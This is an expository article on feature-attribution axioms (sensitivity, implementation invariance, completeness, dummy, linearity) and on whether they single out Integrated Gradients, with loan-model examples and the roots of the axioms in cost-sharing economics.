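# Axioms and impossibility theorems for feature attribution

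## What a feature attribution is and why researchers turned to axioms

A feature attribution divides one prediction of a machine-learning model among its inputs, giving each input a number for how much it contributed. Researchers have applied attributions to intensive-care alerts, cancer diagnoses and the design of clinical trials, and engineers use them to find faults in their models. Two of the best-known methods, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, date from 2017. Their inventors argued that a good attribution should have certain properties, which they called axioms, and cited proofs that their methods have them.

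### A loan model

A model here is a function that takes in numbers and returns a number. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on two features (the model's inputs), annual income in thousands of dollars and years of credit history:

$$\text{score} = 20 + 0.5 \times \text{income} + 2 \times \text{years}$$

An applicant with an income of 60 and 2 years of history scores 54. The model's gradient is the list of rates at which the score changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The rates are 0.5 for income and 2 for years of history, and they are the same for every applicant because the model is linear.

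How much income contributed to the score of 54 depends on what the applicant is compared with. This reference input is called the baseline, though some methods use a whole distribution of reference inputs. Suppose the baseline is a typical applicant with an income of 40 and 10 years of history, who scores 60. The first applicant's extra 20 of income adds 10 points, and the missing 8 years of history subtract 16, so the attribution is (+10, −16). The two numbers sum to −6, the applicant's score minus the baseline's. This property is called completeness.

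Nobody quarrels over attributions for a linear model. The trouble starts when features interact, as they do in deep networks and also in this second scoring rule:

$$\text{score} = \text{income} \times \text{years} / 10$$

Now the applicant scores 12 and the baseline 40, a gap of −28. If we change the income first, the score rises from 40 to 60, then drops to 12 when the history shrinks, so income gets +20 and history −48. If we change the history first, the score drops from 40 to 8, then rises to 12, so income gets +4 and history −32. Both divisions add up to −28, and running the model again can't show which is right. Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value, the averaging rule behind SHAP, both give the midpoint in this case, +12 for income and −40 for history.

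The baseline is also a choice. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced Integrated Gradients, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) argued that attribution needs a baseline because people blame a cause by comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. To represent absence, they used a black image for an image model and, for a text model, a vector of zeros in place of the numbers that encode each word.

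### What people want to know

Some users want a general idea of which parts of the input a model relies on. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested that a doctor could see which parts of a retinal photograph led a model to diagnose eye disease, and judge how far to trust the diagnosis. They also used attributions to debug networks. In a chemistry network, several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's architecture. In a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for, the name "charles" pushed the prediction towards a yes-or-no answer.

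Other users have more definite questions. A rejected applicant wants to know whether a higher income would help. This is a question of recourse, meaning a change to the input that would improve the decision. A hospital wants to know whether its X-ray model's estimate of disease depends on a watermark in the corner of the film, which is a spurious feature, one the model ought to ignore. Both are local counterfactual questions, about how the output would change if one feature of this particular input changed by a limited amount. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) formalizes such questions by fixing an input $x$, a feature $j$ and a radius $\delta$, and considering the values $f(x')$, where $x'$ is a copy of $x$ whose feature $j$ has moved by less than $\delta$. The applicant wants to know whether $f$ rises or falls over that range, and the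 hospital wants to know whether it changes at all.

Unlike the division of the −28, these questions have factual answers. Under the second scoring rule, raising the applicant's income from 60 to 70 raises the score from 12 to 14. Someone who had only the attribution might reason that 20 extra units of income added 12 to the score, so another 10 should add about 6, which is three times the actual gain of 2. The guess is too high because the attribution also reflects the model's behaviour near the baseline, where applicants have ten years of history and each unit of income adds five times as much to the score.

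Researchers call an attribution faithful when it agrees with what the model does. The word needs care because, in the example, +12 is a defensible share of the gap from the baseline but a poor guide to what a raise would do. People still use attributions to predict the effects of such changes. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied clinical trials to learn which eligibility criteria they could drop without changing a trial's measured effect on survival. These researchers took a Shapley value close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect. That inference fails in general, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved a theorem showing why.

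### Why tests on data did not settle the matter

By 2017, researchers had devised tests for judging attribution methods. One, from Samek and colleagues in 2015, takes the pixels with the highest attributions, changes them at random and measures how far the model's score drops. A large drop counts in the method's favour. Another measures how much of the attribution falls inside boxes that people have drawn around the objects in photographs.

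Sundararajan and colleagues thought neither test was adequate. Scrambling pixels produces a picture unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. The box test assumes that a model should use only the object, but a network may recognise a cabbage butterfly partly by the leaf it sits on, in which case an attribution that picks out the leaf is correct. They reported that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish between artefacts of perturbing the data, faults in the model and faults in the attribution method.

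If the attribution highlights the watermark on the X-ray, the picture alone can't show whether the model or the method is at fault. The model may rely on the watermark, in which case the method has exposed a bad model, or the model may ignore it, in which case the method is wrong.

Researchers turned to axioms, which are properties of an attribution method that can be checked by proof, without a dataset. They started with two. Under the sensitivity axiom, if an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. Implementation invariance requires equal attributions for two networks that compute the same function. The researchers found that most methods then in use violated one or the other.

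One advantage of axioms is that a proof that a method satisfies one holds for every dataset and architecture the proof covers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, makes this point. Benchmark results lack this generality, and the survey also notes that evaluations on the same benchmarks still reach incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful.

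The proofs guarantee less than they may seem to, though. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves wrote that the axiomatic approach rules out artefacts of the method, which leaves the other two possible sources of error. Even that claim is slightly too strong, because an axiom rules out only the fault it describes. A method can satisfy many axioms and still mislead someone whose question none of them addresses.

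Their objection to perturbed images is also much weaker once the user has chosen a local counterfactual question. The hospital then wants to know the model's output on the altered X-ray, however strange that X-ray looks. Five years later, Bilodeau and colleagues similarly concluded that once the task is clearly defined, simply running the model many times can outperform far more elaborate attribution methods.

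### An inheritance from cost accounting

The axioms came from economics, where the problem was how to divide a shared cost. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for assigning each player in a cooperative game a share of what the group can achieve together, and derived it from a few axioms. The economist Martin Shubik proposed in 1962 that accountants could treat the same axioms as conventions for assigning joint costs within a firm. Shubik (1984) later remarked in *The Cooperative Form, the Value and the Allocation of Joint Costs* that an accountant wants the books to balance and all costs allocated, while an economist thinking in marginal terms may well ask why this is necessary.

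Robert Aumann and Shapley then extended the value to games with so many players that no single player matters. They set out the axioms in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I* (1968), and their book on the subject followed in 1974. The first practical use was in telephone billing. Cornell University bought its telephone service in bulk and had to charge many small users for it. Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978), in *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, used the Aumann-Shapley value to find rates that would be "fair" and cover all costs.

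Young (1985) writes in *Cost Allocation* that all such problems require dividing the costs exactly, with no profit or deficit, when there is "no objective basis at hand" for tying them to particular products. The subject is therefore "ultimately concerned with fairness", and Young suggests testing a fairness principle by asking whether parties with different interests would voluntarily agree to it.

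An example from Samet, Tauman and Zang (1984), in *An Application of the Aumann-Shapley Prices for Cost Allocation in Transportation Problems*, shows how a fair share can differ from the answer to a what-if question. Two depots hold 20 loads each, and two destinations, A and B, want 20 loads each. From the near depot a load costs 10 to ship to A and 15 to B. From the far depot it costs 1,000 and 1,500. The cheapest plan supplies A from the far depot and B from the near one, for a total of 20,300. There are at least three ways to write the bill:

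| Basis of the charge | Per load at A | Per load at B | Total collected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The route each load took | 1,000 | 15 | 20,300 |
| The saving from one load fewer | 1,000 | 1,005 | 40,100 |
| Aumann-Shapley prices | 505 | 510 | 20,300 |

Samet and colleagues reject the first bill because A pays nearly everything, even though it is cheaper to supply from either depot. The second bill charges each place what the firm would save if that place cancelled one load. If B cancels one, the firm saves the 15 it cost to supply B, plus 990 because the near depot can now supply one more of A's loads. These savings are calculated correctly, but charging them as prices would bring in almost twice the total cost. Aumann-Shapley prices are the average cost of the next load as both orders grow together from zero to 20. For the first half of that growth, the near depot supplies both places,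 at 10 a load for A and 15 for B. For the second half, the next load costs 1,000 for A and 1,005 for B. The averages are 505 and 510, and charging these prices recovers exactly the total cost.

A manager deciding whether to cancel a load needs the second row, while one who has to recover 20,300 and wants to divide it fairly among the destinations needs the third.

Dov Samet and Yair Tauman had already worked out how the two kinds of price are related. Samet and Tauman (1982), in *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, start from four requirements. Prices must not depend on the units of measurement. Goods with the same effect on cost must have the same price. If the cost is a sum of two parts, such as labour and materials, the prices must be the sums of the prices for each part. And if cost never falls as output grows from zero to its present level, no price may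 be negative. They proved that every rule obeying all four has the form

$$P_i(F, a) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}(ta)\, d\mu(t)$$

where $F$ is the cost function, $a$ is the list of quantities the firm produces and $\mu$ is a set of non-negative weights. In words, the price of good $i$ adds up its marginal cost, the cost of a little more of it, at points along the straight line from zero to $a$, with some weight on each point. Put all the weight at the end of the line and the price is the marginal cost at current output, which is the gradient. Spread the weight evenly and the result is the Aumann-Shapley price.

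If revenue must also equal total cost, only the even spread meets all the requirements. If instead the fourth requirement is strengthened to apply whenever cost is non-decreasing near current output, whatever happens further away, only the gradient does, up to a constant multiple. No rule can meet both conditions, because with a single good, a multiple of the gradient recovers a cost of $x$ only if the constant is 1, and a cost of $x^2$ only if the constant is ½. The conflict between dividing up a total and describing what happens nearby was therefore visible in the economics literature 35 years before Integrated Gradients.

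Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, extended cost sharing from bills to functions in general. They asked how to divide a change in a function's value among the changes in its variables. For instance, a rise in a firm's bill for imported parts might be divided among the department that ordered more, the one that negotiated the price, and the exchange rate. They use "completeness" for what the cost-sharing literature calls budget balance. Sundararajan went on to co-invent Integrated Gradients, and the 2017 paper applied the same framework to deep networks. Integrated Gradients multiplies each feature's Aumann-Shapley price, computed along a line starting at the baseline, by the feature's change from its baseline value. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, map the cost function to the model, the players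 to the features, and the cost shares to the attributions.

The translation is mathematically exact, but the purpose changes. Users of a telephone exchange need a division of its cost that they can all accept, and no hidden fact about the exchange could show their agreement to be mistaken, whereas the loan applicant is asking about a fact. Sun and Sundararajan were aware of this difference. In their examples, they explain past changes between known values, and they say that their model is not explicitly set up to predict the future. They add that the results could guide decisions. For example, an advertiser who sees a large negative impact attributed to its budget may choose to raise the budget. Whether raising it would help is a local counterfactual question, which the advertiser would have to answer by putting the new budget into the function.

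## Sensitivity, implementation invariance and completeness

Let $F$ be a model that takes in $n$ features and returns one number, $x$ the input that produced a prediction, and $x'$ the baseline. An attribution method is any rule that turns these into $n$ numbers, $A_1$ to $A_n$, one for each feature. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point out that this definition is broad enough to include many rules that don't track importance at all. For example, a rule that assigns 7 to every feature of every model would qualify. Axioms exclude some of these rules, but not all of them.

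### The five axioms

The sensitivity axiom requires $A_i \neq 0$ whenever $x$ and $x'$ differ only in feature $i$ and $F(x) \neq F(x')$, since only that feature could be responsible for the difference in output.

The dummy axiom covers features that make no difference. If changing feature $i$ never changes the output, whatever values the other features take, then $A_i = 0$. An X-ray model that ignores the watermark on every possible film must give the watermark no credit. (The converse, that a zero proves the model ignores the feature, is a separate claim and a false one.)

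Implementation invariance requires equal attributions for $F$ and $G$ whenever $F(z) = G(z)$ for every possible input $z$. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the idea of assigning credit for an output to the inputs doesn't refer to how the network is implemented. They also point out that a network often has more parameters than it needs, so two settings of the parameters can compute the same function. Training may end at either setting, depending on where it started, and this shouldn't affect the attributions. *Explaining Explanations* (2020), which extends Integrated Gradients to interactions between features, adds that without the axiom the scores may encode unimportant details of the model's structure instead of its decisions.

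Completeness fixes the total:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness gives attributions the same unit as the score, so an attribution of +12 accounts for 12 points of the difference between the input's score and the baseline's. Sundararajan and colleagues think this matters most when people use the score as a quantity, as an insurer does in setting premiums, and not just to pick the most likely label. Attributions also have to add up to a meaningful total before they can be reported as percentages. In the group's chemistry network, for example, pairs of atoms joined by a bond accounted for 46% of one molecule's score and all other pairs for −3%.

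Linearity covers models that combine other models. For any constants $a$ and $b$,

$$A(aF + bG) = a\,A(F) + b\,A(G)$$

Suppose the bank averages its two scoring rules. The applicant's attribution was (+10, −16) under the additive rule and (+12, −40) under the multiplicative one, so it must be (+11, −28) under the average. These sum to −17, the gap between the averaged scores of 33 and 50. A team that averages several networks can therefore explain the ensemble by averaging the explanations. This is the same idea as the economists' requirement that prices add up when a cost divides into labour and materials.

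### Where the gradient fails

Engineers who debug a linear model look at each coefficient multiplied by the feature's value. For a deep network the natural counterpart of a coefficient is the gradient, which makes the gradient times the input an obvious attribution method. Sundararajan and colleagues show that it breaks the sensitivity axiom, using a network with one feature:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

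ReLU, a standard building block of deep networks, returns its argument if positive and 0 otherwise. So $f(x)$ equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and $x$ is the only feature that could have raised it. But $f$ is flat at 2, so its gradient there is 0, and multiplying the gradient by any factor still gives an attribution of 0.

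At an input of 2, a small change to $x$ leaves the output of $f$ unchanged, so zero is the correct answer to a local counterfactual question. It is wrong only as an account of the whole distance from 0 to 2, which is the comparison the axiom is about.

Integrated Gradients avoids the problem by collecting gradients all the way from the baseline to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

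As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ moves along the straight line from baseline to input. The integral is the average gradient of the output with respect to feature $i$ along that line, and the factor in front is the distance the feature has moved. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1.

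A computer approximates the integral by sampling gradients at evenly spaced points. Five points, at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, give 0.8 instead of 1, while 25 points give 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough to bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of $F(x) - F(x')$. They recommend comparing the sum with this difference and taking more points if the gap is too large. This check is probably the most useful application of completeness in daily work.

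A second small network shows how narrow the sensitivity axiom is. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) considers $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$ with both features at 1. The gradient is zero for both features, and switching off either one has no effect because the other keeps the output at 1. Both tests therefore give each feature zero credit, although the output is 1 higher than at the baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients gives each feature ½. A method that attributes zero to both features here doesn't violate the axiom, which covers only cases where a single feature differs from the baseline. A photograph differs from a black image in thousands of pixels, so the axiom doesn't directly restrict its attributions. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) presents a method whose attributions are approximately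 complete, but doesn't claim that the method satisfies sensitivity, because the point it compares with the input generally differs from the input in many features.

### What completeness implies

The completeness of Integrated Gradients follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Write $h(\alpha) = F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ for the model's output at each point of the line. By the chain rule,

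$$h'(\alpha) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $h(1) - h(0) = F(x) - F(x')$ on the left and the sum of the attributions on the right.

The proof needs the gradient to exist along the line, except perhaps at isolated points. A ReLU network has kinks where the gradient doesn't exist. The line usually just crosses them, but it can also run along one. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give the example of $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The two features are equal along the whole line, so the partial derivatives exist nowhere on it and Integrated Gradients is undefined. Software will still return a value. Under the common convention that ReLU has slope zero at zero, writing the maximum as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + x_2$ gives (0, 1), while writing it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)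 + x_1$ gives (1, 0). Both expressions define the same function, so in this corner case the computed version of Integrated Gradients violates implementation invariance.

Sundararajan and colleagues treat completeness as a strengthening of the sensitivity axiom, and Sarpong and Commey also list completeness as implying sensitivity. If only feature $i$ differs from the baseline and the output differs too, then by completeness the attributions have a nonzero sum. The other features haven't changed and receive zero attribution, so $A_i$ equals that sum and is nonzero.

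Completeness implies the sensitivity axiom for any method that gives unchanged features zero attribution. Integrated Gradients is such a method because its attributions contain the factor $x_i - x_i'$. Completeness alone is not enough. For example, a rule that always attributes the entire difference in output to the first feature is complete, but it gives the second feature zero even when only the second feature changes.

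The extra condition can fail for methods that follow other paths. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) attributes a model's output to genetic variants by following a path based on the genotypes in a cohort. A variant that left its starting value and later returned to it could receive credit along the path, so the method requires every variant to stay between its values at the start and end of the path.

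Sensitivity doesn't imply completeness. Sarpong and Commey wrongly use the raw gradient as an example, since it lacks sensitivity, as the one-feature network shows. Occlusion is a better example. It resets one feature at a time to its baseline value and records how much the output falls. When only one feature differs from its baseline, the fall is the whole output difference, so the sensitivity axiom holds. Under the multiplicative loan rule, resetting the income from 60 to 40 lowers the score from 12 to 8, and resetting the history from 2 years to 10 raises it from 12 to 60. The attributions are +4 and −48, which sum to −44, but the output difference is −28.

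### Two networks, one function

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues introduced in the same paper, handles flat spots differently. It runs the network on the input and on the baseline and records how much each internal unit's value differs between the two. Then it works backwards from the output, computing multipliers. A ReLU's multiplier is the change in its output divided by the change in its input, and a weighted sum's multipliers are its weights. To get a feature's multiplier, DeepLIFT multiplies along each route from the feature to the output and adds up the results. The feature's attribution is this multiplier times the change in the feature. The procedure imitates the chain rule, with ratios of finite changes in place of gradients. It is fast because it needs only one backward pass.

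In the appendix to their paper, Sundararajan and colleagues test it on two networks:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$g = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

The expressions inside the outer brackets differ only when $x_1 < 1$. In that case neither is positive, so both networks return 0 and therefore agree on every input. Both return 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

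In $f$, the input to the outer ReLU goes from −1 to 1 while the output goes from 0 to 1, so the multiplier there is ½. The inner units have a multiplier of 1, so DeepLIFT assigns 3 × ½ = 1.5 to $x_1$ and −1 × ½ = −0.5 to $x_2$. In $g$, the input to the outer ReLU goes from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is 1. The inner unit turns a change of 3 in $x_1$ into a change of 2, so $x_1$ gets 2 and $x_2$ gets −1. Both sets of attributions satisfy completeness, but they differ even though $f$ and $g$ are the same function.

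As the input moves along the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), the quantity inside the outer ReLU of $g$ first falls from 0 to −⅓ and then climbs to 1. While it is negative, the output doesn't respond to either feature. DeepLIFT misses this because it uses only the end values, 0 and 1, and the outer ReLU has a slope of 1 between them. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe DeepLIFT as replacing the gradient at each nonlinearity with an average gradient, and note that the chain rule doesn't hold in general for averages. Sundararajan and colleagues write the failure as an inequality between ratios, but the two sides as printed are equal because the middle terms cancel. Finite differences do obey the chain rule for a single chain of quantities. The problem arises when several features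 feed into one unit, as $x_1$ and $x_2$ do here.

A network that computes $f$ and $g$ and returns $f - g$ outputs 0 for every input, so neither feature affects the output. DeepLIFT's rules still attribute −0.5 to $x_1$ and +0.5 to $x_2$. The violation of implementation invariance therefore leads to a violation of the dummy axiom.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and passes it down through the network, dividing each unit's share among the units below in proportion to what they fed into it. Its behaviour on the two networks depends on how it treats biases, the constants such as the −1 in $f$:

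| Method | Attribution for $f$ | Attribution for $g$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| Integrated Gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Relevance propagation, ignoring biases | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Relevance propagation, counting biases | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

Sundararajan and colleagues report the attributions that relevance propagation gives when it ignores the biases. On this pair of networks, those attributions are complete but differ between $f$ and $g$. Ancona and colleagues analyse a version that includes the biases, and prove that it equals the gradient times the input in networks whose only nonlinearity is ReLU. Since the gradient depends only on the function, this version gives $f$ and $g$ the same attributions, but they sum to 2 when the output is 1, so it is not complete.

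The appendix uses $f$ to show that deconvolution and guided backpropagation also violate the sensitivity axiom. Both methods discard negative signals when backpropagating through a ReLU. Because $x_2$ enters $f$ with a minus sign, its signal is never positive and its attribution is always zero. Yet lowering $x_2$ from 1 to 0 while $x_1$ stays at 3 raises the output from 1 to 2.

The practical importance of this is less clear. The axiom applies only to networks that agree on every input, and separately trained networks hardly ever do. Exact equivalence does arise with batch normalization layers, which rescale values inside the network. After training, such a layer applies a fixed scale and shift, which engineers can fold into a neighbouring layer without changing any output, but folding can change the attributions from relevance propagation. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing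 Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, use this as a remedy and fold the layers before computing attributions. This generally improved the explanations in all the architectures they tested, though the size of the effect depended on which aspect of quality they measured. It would not help with $f$ and $g$, which contain no such layers. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT approximates Integrated Gradients well most of the time, especially in simple models, but not in recurrent networks that multiply internal signals together, where DeepLIFT also loses completeness.

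Implementation invariance also depends on what counts as the input. The genotype method computes attributions in a space of learned vectors that represent the variants. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* acknowledges that two networks computing the same function with different vectors can get different attributions, and that every method working in such a space shares this limitation. This includes Integrated Gradients as Sundararajan and colleagues apply it to text, where it integrates along a line between vectors that encode words. Their proof covers the function from vectors to outputs, so it does not guarantee invariance for a user who treats the words as the input. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) states a similar precondition for its method, which follows causal links between features. Its proof of implementation invariance holds the causal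 graph and the mechanisms fixed and varies only the model.

### How little the axioms require

Consider a method that runs the model twice, on the input and on the baseline, and divides the difference equally among all the features:

$$A_i = \frac{F(x) - F(x')}{n}$$

The shares add up to the difference, so the method is complete. If the outputs differ, every share is non-zero, so the sensitivity axiom holds. The formula uses only two outputs, which any equivalent network would reproduce, so implementation invariance holds. The formula is also linear in $F$. The method therefore satisfies four of the five axioms, yet it gives no information about any feature. It fails only the dummy axiom, because if the bank added the applicant's telephone number to the inputs and never used it, the number would still get a third of the difference.

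*ESENSC* (2026), which proposes an alternative to SHAP that needs less computation, contains a closely related rule. To show that none of its axioms is redundant, the paper constructs rules that satisfy all of them but one. The rule that fails only the dummy axiom (which the paper calls the null player property) gives each feature its own amount and then splits the remainder equally among all features, whether or not the model uses them.

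The dummy axiom is easy to satisfy too, if one gives up linearity. Divide the difference equally among the features on which the model depends, and give the rest zero. That rule is complete, it meets the sensitivity and dummy axioms, and it is the same for equivalent networks. It fails linearity because a sum of two models, each using one feature, uses both, and the rule then splits the total down the middle whatever each part contributed. Under the multiplicative loan rule, the candidates compare as follows:

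| Method | Income | Years of history | Axioms it breaks |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Gradient × change from baseline | +4 | −48 | sensitivity, completeness |
| Occlusion | +4 | −48 | completeness |
| Equal shares for all features | −14 | −14 | dummy |
| Equal shares for features in use | −14 | −14 | linearity |
| Integrated Gradients | +12 | −40 | none |

Both equal divisions attribute −14 points to the applicant's income. This sign is wrong, because the income is above the baseline and more income never lowers this score, yet each method satisfies four of the five axioms. Occlusion also satisfies four, and its attribution of +4 is exactly the number of points the applicant would lose if their income went back to 40. Counting axioms is therefore a poor way to rank methods. Requiring all five excludes the equal divisions, but methods other than Integrated Gradients may still satisfy them all.

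The same weakness appears in causal attribution. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) studies features that influence one another, as education influences income. It treats linearity, implementation invariance, sensitivity and a causal form of the dummy axiom as standard requirements, but calls them "not sufficiently discriminative" because a method can satisfy them all without respecting the routes by which one feature acts through another.

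### Explaining the function or the mechanism

Some readers will object that implementation invariance discards information an explanation should contain. Two programs can sort a list by different procedures and always return the same result, but explaining how each one sorts requires telling them apart. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for this kind of difference when they try to recover the algorithm a network runs from its internals. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts this approach with attribution because the approach yields a concrete algorithm that people can understand, and develops a test of whether two networks implement the same algorithm. No attribution method that satisfies implementation invariance could serve as such a test for networks that compute the same function.

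The usual reply is that attribution was never meant to do this. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) distinguishes techniques that find the input features with the largest effect on a model's behaviour, such as Integrated Gradients, from techniques that interpret the model's internal reasoning. Sundararajan and colleagues described their aim as understanding input-output behaviour and said they had not addressed the logic employed by the network.

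The reply is a good one as long as people keep to it, which means never citing an attribution as evidence of how a network reasons or of the order in which it uses its inputs. It also doesn't justify the methods that break the axiom. Pahde and colleagues describe relevance propagation and related methods as explaining a prediction from a "message-passing point of view", in which the structure of the network matters by design. The networks $f$ and $g$ do differ inside, since one subtracts 1 after the first ReLU and the other before it, but nobody could work that out from the attributions (1.5, −0.5) and (2, −1), so such a method gives up invariance without describing the mechanism.

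Implementation invariance has no downside for the loan applicant. Two networks that compute the same function return the same score after any rise in income, so if a method gives them different attributions, the applicant can't use the difference to predict the effect of a raise.

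## Whether the axioms single out Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients satisfies all five axioms, but so do infinitely many other methods. To justify preferring it, Sundararajan and colleagues claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, and that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that treats interchangeable features alike. Both claims are false as stated. Later papers repaired them by adding axioms, so the case for Integrated Gradients now depends on how convincing those axioms are.

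### Path methods

Integrated Gradients collects gradients along the straight line from baseline to input, but any other route between the two points also yields an attribution. Let $\gamma(t)$ be a path that starts at the baseline when $t = 0$ and reaches the input when $t = 1$. The path method for $\gamma$ gives feature $i$

$$A_i^\gamma = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(t)\big)\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{dt}(t)\,dt$$

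At each point on the path, the formula multiplies the gradient for feature $i$ by the rate at which that feature changes and adds up the results.

Three divisions of the −28 under the multiplicative loan rule come from paths: income first (+20, −48), history first (+4, −32) and the straight line (+12, −40). To see what the three disagree about, let $u$ be the fraction of the way that income has moved from 40 to 60, and $v$ the fraction that history has moved from 10 years to 2. The rule becomes

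$$\text{score} = 40 + 20u - 32v - 16uv$$

All three paths assign the 20 to income and the −32 to history. They differ only in how they assign the remaining −16, which appears because both features changed. The first path assigns it all to history, the second assigns it all to income, and the straight line splits it equally.

Every path method satisfies the four axioms in the first claim. Completeness follows from the chain rule, as it did for the straight line. The formula uses only gradients of the function, so two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. Linearity holds because the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals. A feature with no effect has a gradient of zero everywhere on the path, so its attribution is zero.

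Sarpong and Commey call Integrated Gradients the most widely used method in the family, but newer members keep appearing. *Causal Integrated Gradients* claims that its method satisfies most of the axioms because it is a path method. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts its path to the model to reduce noise in the attributions. Two models and their sum may then follow three different paths, so the proof of linearity no longer works.

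### Why the first claim needed another axiom

Sundararajan and colleagues credited Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem on cost sharing with the result that only path methods satisfy the four axioms, and gave no proof of their own. Friedman considered monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction, and proved that a cost-sharing rule satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is a weighted average of monotone path methods. The theorem has to include averages because averaging two methods that satisfy these axioms gives another that does. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that the Shapley value is one such average.

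Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, showed that Friedman's theorem doesn't carry over to networks. Friedman's cost functions start at zero and never fall as demand grows, and his cost shares are never negative. A network's output can be lower at the input than at the baseline, and completeness then requires some attributions to be negative. But allowing negative attributions also allows methods that Friedman's setting ruled out.

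Their counterexample uses $F = x_1 x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). The path raises $x_2$ to 1, then raises $x_1$ to 1, then returns $x_2$ to 0. The output stays at 0 on the first leg, rises to 1 on the second and returns to 0 on the third, so $x_1$ gets +1 and $x_2$ gets −1. A monotone path has to keep $x_2$ at 0, where the output is always 0, so it gives (0, 0), and so does any average of monotone paths. Attribution along the non-monotone path therefore isn't in Friedman's class, even though it satisfies all four axioms.

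The same detour breaks the sensitivity axiom. For $F = x_1(1 - x_2)$, the output rises from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and only $x_1$ differs between them. But the output rises only on the third leg, where $x_2$ is changing, so $x_2$ gets all the credit and $x_1$ gets none. Monotone paths preserve sensitivity, but *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) makes too strong a claim in stating that an arbitrary path preserves it along with completeness and implementation invariance.

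The claim might be true if "path methods" included paths that double back, but it would then exclude very little. In the loan example, a path can go around the rectangle between baseline and input before following the straight line. Each lap moves 16 points from one feature to the other. After a hundred laps in one direction, income gets +1,612 and history −1,640, and the two still sum to −28. Lundstrom and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that averages of paths of bounded length are the only methods satisfying the four axioms.

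Paths that double back have a use in attributing a prediction to a unit inside the network. Researchers follow the unit's value as the input moves along a straight line, and that value may well fall and rise again on the way.

For attributions to the inputs, Lundstrom and colleagues rule out such paths with an axiom they call non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls when any feature moves from its baseline value towards its input value, then no attribution may be negative. The detour violates this axiom because it gives $x_2$ an attribution of −1, even though $x_1 x_2$ never falls as either feature grows from zero. With the axiom added, they proved the intended result for smooth models: a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity exactly when it is a weighted average of monotone path methods.

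Friedman's theorem requires non-decreasing functions, but networks can decrease. A smooth model has bounded slopes on a bounded region, so the proof adds a linear function steep enough to make the sum non-decreasing. Friedman's theorem then applies to the sum and to the linear function separately, and by linearity, subtracting the linear function's attributions from the sum's gives the model's. A further theorem extends the result to ReLU networks, provided that almost none of the paths spend any time on a kink.

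Samet and Tauman had already imposed the same condition on prices. For the loan applicant, the condition limits the income attribution to values from +4 to +20 and the history attribution to values from −48 to −32. Every pair of attributions within those limits that sums to −28 comes from some monotone path, so the repaired theorem still leaves infinitely many candidates.

### Symmetry and the straight line

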